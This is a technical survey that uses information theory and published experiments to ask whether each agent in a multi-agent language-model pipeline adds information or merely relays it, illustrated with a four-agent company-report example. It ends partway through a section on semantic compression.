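# Measuring whether each step in a multi-agent pipeline adds information or only relays it

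## What it means for a step to contribute

In a multi-agent pipeline, several language-model agents work on one task in a set order, each receiving output from the agents before it. Developers use these pipelines to draft reports, write software, read medical records and analyse data. The design borrows from office work, with one agent gathering material, another working on it, a third writing it up and a fourth approving it. Each agent produces text and costs money to run, but it may not improve the result. An agent can fluently restate what it receives and leave the final answer no more likely to be right.

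### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is such a model given a task and, usually, tools for querying a database, running a program or editing a file. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that reason, plan and act in repeated cycles and adapt to feedback. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Building effective agents*, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for systems in which program code fixes the steps. A pipeline is a workflow in that sense. Researchers commonly use "agent" more loosely, for any model with its own role, even if that role is only to process one text once.

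*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) represents the common multi-agent layouts as graphs. A pipeline is a path in which each agent after the first reads its predecessor's output, and the last agent's output is the system's answer. An orchestrator layout is a star, with a central agent that assigns work and combines the results. In a debate, all the agents work on the same question, read one another's arguments and may revise their answers, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The other agents can therefore outvote a poor debater, but in a strict pipeline all the evidence has to pass through a poor stage to reach the answer.

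Pure pipelines are probably not the most common design. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), layouts with a central orchestrator or router are the most frequent among published case studies of deployed systems on one development platform. But work also passes between agents in those layouts, so much of what holds for a pipeline holds for any path that work takes through them.

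A stage is one agent's turn in the pipeline, and a handoff is where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a single agent, which keeps its intermediate reasoning in one continuous chain, with a sequential system, which turns that reasoning into explicit messages. Pipelines differ in what else each agent receives. The pipeline in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) has a collector, an evaluator and a decider, and the decider never sees the original text. In *MARC v1* (2026), a framework for clinical reasoning, every agent gets the original input along with its predecessor's output. If the first agent drops a fact, a later one can recover it in the clinical system but not in the other.

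A pipeline of four agents that produces a report on a listed company can serve as the main example. A researcher collects figures from the company's filings and a market database. An analyst works out growth, margins and debt and draws a conclusion. A writer turns the analysis into prose and tables, and a reviewer approves the draft or sends it back. Real systems are similar. *MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a market-research system with a researcher, a writer and a reviewer that produces a six-page report in seven minutes for about a dollar. *FinTeam* (2025) splits financial reporting among a document analyzer, an analyst, an accountant and a consultant.

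A relay is a stage whose output is no more useful for reaching the right result than its input. The stage's effort and the length of its output don't count, and a stage that makes things worse is a relay too, as is one that changes nothing. The definition also needs a standard for "the right result". The writer in the example may do a great deal for a client who wants a readable document but nothing for the accuracy of the figures. It contributes by the first standard but is a relay by the second, so anyone who measures it has to say which standard applies.

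### Four things a stage can add

A step contributes most plainly when it brings in an outside signal, meaning evidence the system did not already have. The researcher does this when a database query returns last quarter's revenue. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, base their whole account on the distinction between evidence that all stages share, such as the prompt and the retrieved documents, and private signals that arrive at a particular stage, such as a tool's output or a test result. They argue that planners, workers and critics that run on the same model and read the same context "mainly transform and relay shared evidence".

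A tool call does not always add useful outside information. Ao and colleagues asked a model four-option questions about 200 fictional entities, and it scored 24.3%, no better than guessing. With a lookup tool, it scored 82.7%. Access to Wikipedia did not help on general-knowledge questions, because the model already knew most of what Wikipedia offered. It scored 87.2% with access and 90.7% without, but the two prompts also differed in other ways, so the small drop is little evidence that access hurt.

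Further computation on the same evidence is harder to classify. Suppose the filings show revenue up from $500 million to $600 million and operating profit down from $60 million to $54 million. The analyst calculates that the margin fell from 12% to 9%, without any new evidence. A theorem in information theory states that processing cannot create information about the answer, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which no real reader has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext in principle carries the same information as the plain text, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code, so decryption adds information that the reader can use. The paper defines usable information as the part of the information in a text that a given reader, with limited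 computing power, can turn into better answers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what such readers can learn from data.

The analyst's contribution therefore depends on which agent reads its output next. If the writer would have done the division correctly anyway, the analyst has saved it a step but has not improved the report.

Selection and compression help the next reader by removing material. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) attributes much of the usefulness of computation to "getting rid of the hay-stack, leaving only the needle". There is good evidence that this works between language models. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested small models that condensed long documents and larger models that answered questions from the summaries alone. On a set of company filings, summaries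 from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters preserved 97% of the accuracy that the large model GPT-4o reached without a compressor. On synthetic patient records they beat that baseline by four percentage points, so the shorter text served the reader better. When the compressors failed, the summary contained a wrong answer, contained no answer, or lacked details that the answer needed, with roughly equal frequency. A compressing stage always discards something, and whether the loss matters depends on the task.

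The remaining way a step can contribute is by performing a check that could have failed. A reviewer who compares each figure in the draft with the filing does this, because a wrong figure would have changed the outcome. The reviewer in *MaRGen* scores page images of the report from 1 to 10 on clarity and on layout, so a clear, well-designed table with the wrong revenue can get full marks. It does not check the figures, but it may still improve the layout.

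In *ReasModel* (2026), a system for mathematical modelling, a coordinating agent compares the numbers in a report with the records left by the computations and returns any mismatch to the writer. Gao and Xiao (2026) go further in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, which describes a pipeline that re-analyses 324 finance papers. Someone other than the agent that did the work always checks it, and each step's files must pass a scripted test before the pipeline moves on. They grant that agents can still make mistakes that get past both the scripts and the audits, but a check can miss some mistakes and still be one that could have failed.

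These categories overlap. A reviewer who looks up the filing brings in an outside signal and uses it to perform a check. A reviewer who only rereads the draft adds no outside signal but may notice that two numbers in it are inconsistent, which counts as further computation. Ao and colleagues distinguish rereading from running a test. This distinction is sharp for an ideal decision maker but somewhat blurred for an actual model, which can catch on a second reading what it missed on the first.

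### Why the wording is a poor guide

Comparing the text that goes into a stage with the text that comes out is not a reliable measure of contribution, because a stage can reword everything without adding information or add important information by changing only a few words.

If the writer receives "operating margin fell from 12% to 9%" and produces "profitability came under some pressure", every word has changed and the client has lost the figures. Kim and colleagues describe another case, from a Minecraft planning test, in which an orchestrator split the task of crafting a wall among three agents. One researched the recipe, which a single instant lookup supplies, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third crafted the wall. The first two could do their jobs correctly and still add nothing.

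Messages can also be full of fresh reasoning but contain hardly any checking. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, collected 41,330 records of agents working in groups of three and had a model label what each response contained. In the simplest sequential design, reasoning appeared in more than 92% of responses on every type of task. Verification, meaning an attempt to trace the logic backwards to see whether it holds, appeared in at most 1.2%. In debates, it appeared in about 30% to 44%. The labels don't show whether the verification actually checked anything, so these numbers are only a reason for suspicion about sequential designs.

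Unchanged text is just as ambiguous. Suppose one reviewer checks forty figures against the filings, finds them all correct and returns the draft unchanged, while a second reviewer approves every draft. Both return the same text, but only the first review gives the client reason to be more confident, because how informative an approval is depends on how often the reviewer would have stopped a bad draft. Comparing the texts can't show this, so someone has to find out what the reviewer does when a figure is wrong.

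### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory offers a way to state all this exactly. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit; if one answer has a 90% chance of being right, the entropy is about 0.47 bits; if the answer is certain, it is zero. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. With H for entropy, the mutual information between a message X and the right answer Y is

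I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the uncertainty before reading the message minus the uncertainty that remains after it. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for a reader who already holds some third thing. It is the quantity that matters for a stage in a pipeline, since the next reader never starts from nothing.

A small example shows why the condition matters. A company files its accounts in either dollars or euros, and the writer has labelled the table in the report either "dollars" or "euros". Suppose, artificially, that the two are independent coin flips, and a reviewer has to decide whether the label is right. With only the draft, the reviewer has a 50% chance of being correct, which is one full bit of uncertainty, and rereading the draft doesn't reduce it. Someone with only the filing is equally uncertain, but anyone with both can tell whether the label is right. So the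 filing's currency alone has zero mutual information with the answer, but it has one bit of conditional mutual information given the label. If the database that supplies the currency were wrong one time in ten, the reviewer would be 90% sure after the lookup, and the lookup would provide 0.53 bits.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case with the same structure, in which one agent knows the type of connector a customer ordered and another knows the type that was delivered. If the agents exchange only their estimates of whether the types match, each sends "50%" and neither learns anything, although both estimates are correct. In a larger version of the task, with several specifications to compare, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. A stage can therefore report honestly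 on decisive evidence without passing on anything useful.

Outside such toy cases, nobody can compute these quantities exactly because there are too many possible texts. He et al. estimate the mutual information between a document and its summary by comparing how probable the summary is given that document with how probable it is given other documents. Their estimate tracks accuracy on later questions quite well. But it measures how much of the document the summary preserves, so a summary that covers a company's history in detail can score high even if it omits the company's debt.

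### What depends on the answer

Extra agents cost money and don't always improve results. Kim and colleagues found that multi-agent layouts used between 58% and 515% more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, than a single agent. On financial analysis, the best layout scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. The agents in that task divided up regulatory news, company filings and operations, so each could contribute its own evidence. On the Minecraft planning test, every multi-agent layout did worse than the single agent, by up to 70%. Zhao and colleagues, who worked with small open models, found the single agent most accurate in 13 of 30 combinations of model and task.

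Whether a step contributes also matters for reliability, because each handoff can drop or distort information, and a relay adds nothing to offset that risk. It matters for accountability too, meaning who must answer for an outcome and can face sanctions for it. A client who sees that an analyst, a writer and a reviewer have handled a report may assume that somebody checked the figures. *MARC v1* logs every intermediate output so that developers can trace an error to a particular agent, which helps with repairs but doesn't settle who must answer for the harm.

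Anthropic advises developers to add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes". Researchers have used different methods to study whether added steps meet that standard. Theorists have proved limits on what a relay can do. Experimenters have sent messages down long chains, planted errors to see how far they spread, swapped one message for another, removed agents one at a time, and compared teams with single agents at equal cost. Others have examined logs of real runs. Older research covers human organisations and how people assign blame when many people have worked on something.

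## What information theory proves about relays

A stage that works only from the message it receives can't give the next reader more information about the right answer than that message contained. This result, the data processing inequality, holds however capable the stage is, and most theoretical arguments against long pipelines rest on it. But it compares what ideal readers could learn from each message by drawing every possible inference, and much of the disagreement about multi-agent systems is about how far real language models are from that ideal.

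### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the right answer, X the text that a stage receives and M the text that it produces. Suppose the stage makes M from X alone, with at most some randomness unrelated to Y. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X).

A reader who has X can always do at least as well as a reader who has only M. The first reader can run the stage privately, obtain a message just as informative as M, and then do whatever the second reader would have done. Tran and Kiela use this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to conclude that an ideal predictor with a system's full context makes no more errors than one that sees only the messages between agents.

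Counting bits gives the size of the loss as well. Anyone who has X learns nothing further about Y from M, so the two texts together carry I(Y; X). The total must be the same for someone who reads M first and X afterwards, which makes it I(Y; M) + I(Y; X | M). Hence

I(Y; X) − I(Y; M) = I(Y; X | M).

The right-hand side is the information about Y that someone who has read the output could still gain from the input. It is never negative, and it is zero when the stage has kept everything relevant to Y, even if it discarded the rest. For example, if a client asks about profitability, a writer who passes on the operating margin but drops the auditor's name loses nothing relevant.

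The inequality applies only when M comes from X alone, so it doesn't cover a researcher who queries a database or a reviewer who opens the filing. If every stage also receives the original documents, X has to include them.

### Why more bits can mean a worse decision

Statisticians call M a garbling of X if someone could produce M by processing X, with or without added noise. In the early 1950s David Blackwell proved a theorem about garblings that is stronger than the data processing inequality. As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains, he showed that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. The argument about the two readers already shows that a signal is at least as good as any garbling of it. The harder half is the converse, that if M is not a garbling of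 X, M is better than X for some decision.

Mutual information doesn't determine which of two signals is more useful. The following case takes its probabilities from an example by Rauh and colleagues but changes the story. Suppose 37.5% of draft reports have no error, 37.5% have wrong figures and 25% have misleading prose. A manager can send each draft to the analyst, who repairs figures, or to the writer, who repairs prose.

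A screening agent labels half the drafts "probably fine" and the rest "suspect". Of the "probably fine" drafts, 75% have no error and 25% have wrong figures. Of the "suspect" drafts, 50% have wrong figures and 50% have misleading prose. A routing agent instead labels half the drafts "analyst" and the rest "writer". Of the "analyst" drafts, 50% have no error and 50% have wrong figures. Of the "writer" drafts, 50% have misleading prose, 25% have no error and 25% have wrong figures.

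The screening label carries 0.66 bits about the state of the draft, and the routing label only 0.31. Yet a manager who makes the best use of the screening label gets 37.5% of all drafts repaired, compared with 50% for the routing label. This is because the screening agent is good at recognising clean drafts, for which the manager's choice makes no difference. So a stage that provides many bits may not help with a particular decision.

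### Pipelines as delegated decisions

Ao and colleagues apply these ideas to whole systems of agents. In their model, B stands for the evidence that all stages share, including the base model, and Z for a private signal that reaches only one stage. Stages send each other messages drawn from the information they have, and the last stage chooses an action based on a final message, M. A loss function scores the action against the right answer. The model allows no loops, but it can represent a review cycle by treating each round as an additional stage.

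Their Proposition 6 shows that such a network's expected loss can't be lower than that of a single ideal decision maker who holds B and every private signal Z. The network's final action is a garbling of B and the private signals, so the ideal decision maker could imitate the entire network. If no stage receives a private signal, the ideal decision maker needs only the prompt and the documents to do at least as well as any arrangement of planners, workers and critics.

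Ao and colleagues treat the shared base model as common evidence, so a stage that runs on a different model arguably adds a private signal, even without a tool, if that model contains information the others don't.

Theorem 7 covers the case where all evidence is shared and the final message has a fixed maximum size. The best network then does exactly as well as a single encoder that reads the shared evidence and chooses a message for an ideal reader. The number of roles therefore doesn't affect the best achievable performance, and the designer only has to choose what the message should keep.

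Theorem 8 gives the price of a bad message. Suppose the last stage reports probabilities, and a proper scoring rule marks them, meaning a rule under which honest probabilities get the best average score. Let H be the full evidence. The extra loss from deciding on M instead of H equals the average distance between the beliefs that H supports and the beliefs that M supports. The scoring rule determines how to measure that distance. Under the Brier score it is the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities. Under logarithmic loss, which charges a forecaster for the improbability they assigned to what turned out to be true, the average is

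I(Y; H | M),

the same quantity that came out of the bit count above. If the filings support 95% confidence that a company can pay its debts, and the writer's summary supports only 70%, the loss in that one case is 0.29 bits.

Chu and Shen tested this formula on tasks for which they could calculate the loss exactly. Two agents each saw a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code, and the code was informative only when both bits were known. They compared a system that pooled the agents' probability estimates with a model that read all the evidence. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the penalty for pooling was within 0.020 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the theoretical loss across nine settings. The 9-billion-parameter version deviated further because it misjudged some probabilities and made mistakes even with the full evidence. The tasks were synthetic and had a known distribution, but the results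 show that the formula can predict the errors of an actual language model.

### One bit through a noisy chain

In a serial pipeline where M₀ is the original evidence and each message depends only on the one before it, the total loss under logarithmic scoring is the sum of each stage's loss, I(Y; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ). No term can be negative, so a later stage can't recover what an earlier one lost.

Suppose the answer is a single bit, such as whether a company's margin rose or fell, with both equally likely. Each stage passes the bit on but independently flips it 10% of the time. After two stages, the message is right if neither stage flipped it (81%) or if both did (1%), for a total of 82%. Each further stage cuts the remaining advantage over guessing by a fifth.

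| Stages | Accuracy | Bits remaining | Bits lost at the latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 82.0% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Information falls much faster than accuracy. After five stages, the message is still 16 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, but it has lost 92% of its information.

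The losses in the last column are a poor guide to which stage is at fault. All five stages are equally error-prone, yet the first accounts for about half of the total loss because it receives the most information. Order also matters when the stages differ. A stage that flips the bit 20% of the time loses 0.72 bits if it comes before a stage that flips it 10% of the time, and 0.36 bits if it comes after, although the final accuracy is 74% either way. A stage's measured loss therefore depends on its position as well as its error rate.

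Real stages differ from this chain because they handle many claims at once, their errors are not independent, and prose often repeats a fact, which protects it. The theorem also doesn't imply a loss at every handoff. Ao and colleagues point out that a long chain can preserve the relevant beliefs while a short one destroys them, although accuracy in their own relay experiment fell sharply once agents had to work from messages alone.

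### Checks that add evidence and checks that reread

A chain that has lost information can recover if new information enters. Corollary 9 considers a last stage that has the message M and receives another signal W from a check. W can't harm an ideal reader, who can ignore it. It improves at least one possible decision unless it is redundant, meaning that someone could have generated it from M without knowing anything more about the answer. Rereading M produces only redundant signals, so self-criticism without new evidence doesn't change the best achievable result.

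In the noisy chain, a reviewer at the end of the third stage will be right 75.6% of the time, no matter how often it rereads the message. If it can also look up the original in a database that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the chain's, its accuracy rises to 90%. The lookup adds 0.41 bits of information beyond the relayed message.

The relayed message no longer helps the reviewer choose an answer. Whenever it conflicts with the database, the reviewer should believe the database, so accuracy would be 90% even without the message. The message still carries 0.07 bits, because agreement between the two sources justifies more confidence. The three earlier stages would therefore score zero on a measure that counts only right and wrong answers, but slightly above zero on one that scores confidence.

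A stage can also help by giving the system more actions to choose from. Ao and colleagues prove that a system with access to a human reviewer does best by passing on a case exactly when the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the expected loss from review, including the cost and delay of review. An agent that applies this rule well reduces losses without adding evidence about the answer.

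### Readers with limited computing power

These theorems assume an ideal reader, who never overlooks an implication and so gains nothing from rereading the same evidence. Language models do overlook implications, so more work on the same evidence can improve their answers. Suppose three agents each read the original bit, misread it independently one time in ten, and take a majority vote. Their vote is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the same three agents in a chain.

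That result depends heavily on the agents being independent. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model agents that share a base model as also sharing some of their failures. If the three agents make the same reading in half of all cases, the vote is right only 93.6% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 95%.

To define usable information formally, Xu and colleagues start from a family of predictors, V, which contains all the ways the reader is able to turn a text into a forecast. For each text, they take the member of V that predicts the answer best and record its average logarithmic loss, H_V(Y | X). The usable information is the improvement over predicting with no text at all:

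I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information. Suppose the writer can put at most 70% probability on the correct direction of the margin when given only revenue and profit, but puts 98% on it after reading the analyst's calculation. The average loss falls from 0.51 to 0.03 bits, so the analyst has added 0.49 bits of usable information. The analyst has added no mutual information, because the margin could already be calculated from the revenue and profit figures.

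Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, disputes that wording, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Both descriptions fit the same mathematics. The inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information, which is a different quantity.

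That difference can be nearly total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are short to write down, so by the classical measures it learned almost nothing.

The value of a test can also depend on the reader's limits. Ao and colleagues treat the result of running a program as a new outside signal. But if the system already holds both the program and the test data, an ideal reader could work out the result without running anything, so the test is redundant in the sense of Corollary 9. A language model often mispredicts what code will do, so it still learns something from the result. The advice to run the test is sound, but it rests on the model's limits as much as on the theorem.

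A complete message may also be useless to a limited reader. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some tasks, a limited reader makes no errors with the raw context but does hardly better than a coin toss with a shorter message that keeps everything relevant to the right action. This is an existence proof with a specially constructed reader, so it doesn't show that the problem is common. The paper divides the total loss into what the sender leaves out, what the reader fails to take in, and what the reader takes in but fails to act on. Theorem 8 assumes an ideal reader, so it covers only the sender's omissions.

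Chu and Shen directly observed a receiver fail. They sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked for one of them. Given the same message in both runs, the model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 when allowed 32,768.

### When a long context costs more than a handoff

Tran and Kiela themselves identify another weakness in the comparison with a single ideal decision maker. Models often use long or cluttered contexts poorly. Call the full context C and the part that a single agent can effectively use D. The data processing inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as either D or the messages M of a multi-agent system. It doesn't determine whether D or M is more informative, since neither comes from the other. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that a single agent will do better with a clean context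 and that a well-structured pipeline can match or beat it as the context degrades. Their experiments with an equal allowance of reasoning mostly favoured the single agent.

Anchan and Sen calculate when a chain of fresh agents should become more reliable than a single agent. In their model, a single agent becomes less reliable as material accumulates in its context. A chain avoids that decline but risks losing information in each summary passed between agents. In their example, agents reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while a single agent's failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. If each handoff adds a risk of roughly 2%, one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain does better on longer ones. For long ledgers, the best arrangement gives each agent four or five transactions, because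 handing off after every transaction adds more risk from summaries than it avoids.

If reliability doesn't depend on the length of the context, then in their model the single agent is never worse at any length, as the sceptics claim. The theorems for and against pipelines are therefore compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about how a long context affects a model.

The authors also measured the decline and the handoff cost for a real model on a ledger task, and predicted that a chain would win from a depth of 10 steps. It won at all three depths they tried (20, 50 and 100), with a success rate within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. Because they tried nothing shorter than 20 steps, they confirmed that the chain wins on long tasks but not the depth at which it starts to win. They also tested only one model on one task.

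In this account, the benefit comes from the shorter context. A single agent that summarises its own work and starts afresh gets the same benefit, with the same drawback. In the main example, the analyst might improve the report just by handing the writer one page instead of a hundred, and a developer could get the same gain by having one agent clear its context halfway through.

### Evidence that counts only in combination

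*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper mainly about auditing published comparisons, examines when communication could add any information. Each agent receives some shared context and possibly a private piece of evidence. Proposition 3.1 shows that if the private pieces together reveal nothing about the answer beyond the shared context, no exchange of messages can either, whatever its form or length. The proof again uses the data processing inequality, since the transcript comes entirely from the evidence that the agents started with.

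The paper's result applies to an ideal reader in a system without outside tools, so it doesn't show that a debate must do worse than a set of independent attempts by one model using the same total compute. That remains an empirical question. An information gain requires private evidence, but the agents must also disclose that evidence, pass it on and interpret it correctly.

The words "taken together" matter because some evidence is informative only in combination. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits gives zero bits of information about the answer, because the unknown bits leave it equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing all three determines the answer, which gives one full bit of information.

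In a pipeline, an agent that forwards only what seems relevant to the answer would correctly judge that its bit reveals nothing on its own and drop it, and the answer would be permanently lost. Duplicate evidence is the opposite case, because each piece is useful alone but adds nothing to the other. If two researchers fetch the same revenue figure, the second report adds no information. A stage's contribution therefore depends on which other stages are present.

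Relevance can also depend on a question that only a later stage knows. Chu and Shen use a standard result from the study of communication, in which one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. If the table's holder has to send its message first, it needs a number of bits roughly proportional to the table's size to be reliable. If the other agent can ask first, a table of 64 entries needs six bits for the question and one for the reply. In their experiment with a tight limit on message length, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, against 74 when the table's holder sent as many rows as would fit. A more compact code removed the advantage for tables of up to 64 entries. Strict pipelines pass work in one direction, so the researcher in the main example has to guess which figures the reviewer will want, and the reviewer can't ask for anything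 it leaves out.

### What a measure of contribution has to compare

A measure of what a stage adds therefore has to compare how well the particular reader that will use the text reaches the right answer from the stage's output with how well it does from the stage's input. Measuring how many bits the output carries about the source is not enough, and neither is measuring the stage's accuracy in isolation.

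There are two ways to set up that comparison, and they can give different answers. *Conditional probing* (2021), which concerns the internal representations of neural networks, distinguishes between them. One replaces the input with the output and takes the difference in usable information:

I_V(output → Y) − I_V(input → Y).

The other gives the reader both texts and asks what the output adds to the input:

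I_V(output → Y | input).

Replacement is the right comparison when each agent sees only its predecessor's message. The result can be negative, for example when a writer turns precise figures into vague prose. The comparison with both texts suits a pipeline that also forwards the earlier material. Its result is never negative in theory, because the reader can ignore the extra text.

Models can't be relied on to ignore what they read. Researchers have also measured how much each step adds in a single model's reasoning. *ReCEval* (2023) scored each step by the usable information it adds beyond the preceding ones, and tested the score on chains with a repeated step. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) estimated the gain from steps that human labellers had marked as correct, wrong or neutral. Wrong steps had a much lower gain than correct ones, and neutral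 steps had a negative gain on average, so a relay that looks harmless could also make the next agent perform slightly worse.

Everything else has to stay the same in both conditions. Ao and colleagues warn that if one system has more tools, more retrieved text or room for a longer final message, its advantage may come from the added information rather than from the division of labour. The XOR case shows that the other stages must also stay fixed, and that the result holds only for that set of stages. Because a model can gain from computation alone, a stage that passes the test may still be a poor use of money if the next agent could have done the same work with the same extra tokens.

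A direct way to test the analyst in the main example is to run the pipeline twice on each of many companies, once with the analyst and once with a stage that forwards the researcher's figures unchanged, and score the finished reports against the filings. This is called a pass-through test. If the scores don't differ, the analyst is a relay when used with that writer and reviewer on those companies.

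## Relay chains: what is lost when only the message travels

In a relay chain, only the first agent sees the source, and every later agent works from its predecessor's message. Few real pipelines are this strict, but the restriction makes losses easy to measure because later agents can't repair them from the source. Researchers have measured losses ranging from almost nothing to almost everything, and much of the difference comes from the instructions the agents received.

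### Answering a question from another agent's notes

Ao and colleagues tested their theorems on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. A single agent saw each question and answered it. In the three-stage relay, the first agent wrote two or three paragraphs about the question, the second reasoned through the options from those paragraphs, and the third chose a letter from the second agent's text. They used two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini.

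| Stages | gpt-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 41.2% | – |
| 3 | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 22.5% | – |

The five-stage chain scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it lost all the information useful for answering the questions. With only 200 distinct questions, the gap below 25% is probably noise.

The prompt explains part of the fall. The first agent's instructions were to describe what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but "Do NOT answer the question." An agent that follows them withholds its answer, which is the most useful thing it could pass on. It may also leave out the four options, and then the last agent can only guess which letter goes with which answer.

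The scores fit this explanation, because nearly all of the loss came at the first handoff. If the second handoff had destroyed the same share of the remaining advantage over guessing, the three-stage chain would have scored about 29%, not 43.5%. So the experiment shows that a relay can destroy nearly all the information about an answer the model knows, but 41.2% is a poor estimate of what a sensibly instructed pipeline would lose.

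Ao and colleagues also compared the probabilities that gpt-4.1-mini gave the four answer letters when it saw the question with those it gave at the end of the relay. The further the probabilities had moved on a question, the more accuracy fell, with a correlation of 0.72 in three-stage relays and 0.44 in five-stage relays. Some correlation was inevitable because the single agent was usually right, so probabilities that moved a long way usually moved away from the right answer.

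They then kept the three stages but had the first agent send only its probabilities for A, B, C and D. On 50 questions, this chain scored 75.2% and the prose chain scored 58.1%. The prose chain scored 43.5% on all 200 questions, so the 50 were evidently easier, and comparing 75.2% with 43.5% would exaggerate the benefit. The 17-point gap on the 50 questions has two causes. Reporting probabilities in effect answers the question, which the prose prompt forbade, and the last agent only had to pick the largest number. A fairer test would have let the first agent state its answer and reasons in prose.

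The largest gain in the study, from 24.3% to 82.7% with the lookup tool described earlier, came from a single agent, so it does not show whether extra stages help. Ao and colleagues also tested a team in which two agents used search tools and a third combined their reports. The team scored 89.8% on the MMLU questions whether the first two agents searched different sources or both searched Wikipedia, no better than one agent without tools.

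### Summaries written for a known question

Losses are much smaller when the first model has the question and writes its message to include what the answer requires. In the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier, the compressing model received both the question and the document, and the better summaries reduced accuracy little or not at all.

They also wanted to compare compressors without testing each one with every predictor, the larger model that answers from the summary. Their estimate of mutual information serves this purpose. Take N documents, and let p(z | x) be the probability that a language model assigns to the summary z after reading the document x. The score of a summary is

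log p(z | x) − log [ (1/N) Σ p(z | x′) ],

where the sum runs over all N documents, including x. The estimate is the average score over many summaries. The smallest compressors sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly took the probabilities from a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters from another family.

With 100 company filings, a summary that fits only its own filing scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. One that fits two filings equally well scores 5.6 bits, and one that fits all of them equally well scores zero. With N filings, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, however detailed the summary is. Compressors with 3 billion parameters already came close to that ceiling on filings, which is unsurprising because the company's name alone can identify a filing. Near the ceiling, the measure can't distinguish a good summary from a mediocre one.

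Below the ceiling, it gives a clear ranking. Summaries from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model led to more accurate answers than those from the 1.5-billion version, were 4.6 times more concise and carried 5.5 times as many bits per token. Because the larger model wrote much less, it needed only 1.3% more computation per summary. Asking for three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy.

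Enlarging the compressor also improved accuracy more than enlarging the predictor. On patient records, raising the compressor from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while raising the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by 12%. This is expected if the predictor can't recover what the summary omits. But the comparison somewhat favours the compressor, because the smallest compressor was very weak and the smallest predictor was already strong. For the main example, the result suggests that a developer should not use a small model for the agent that reads the filings.

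### Whether different cases still look different

A summary can stay on topic and still blur the distinction that the next agent needs. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* measures this in a three-agent pipeline. A collector writes a neutral report on a case, an evaluator turns the report into an assessment, and a decider turns the assessment into a label.

The measure uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each true label, such as "false" or "half-true", the author averages the points of all texts with that label. The separation S is the average distance between these label averages, taken over all pairs of labels. The loss at a stage is

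100 × (S at the input − S after the stage) / S at the input.

| Task | Separation at input | After evaluator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking political claims | 0.1480 | 0.1328 | 10.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.2077 | 0.1491 | 28.2% |
| Medical triage | 0.4433 | 0.4029 | 9.1% |

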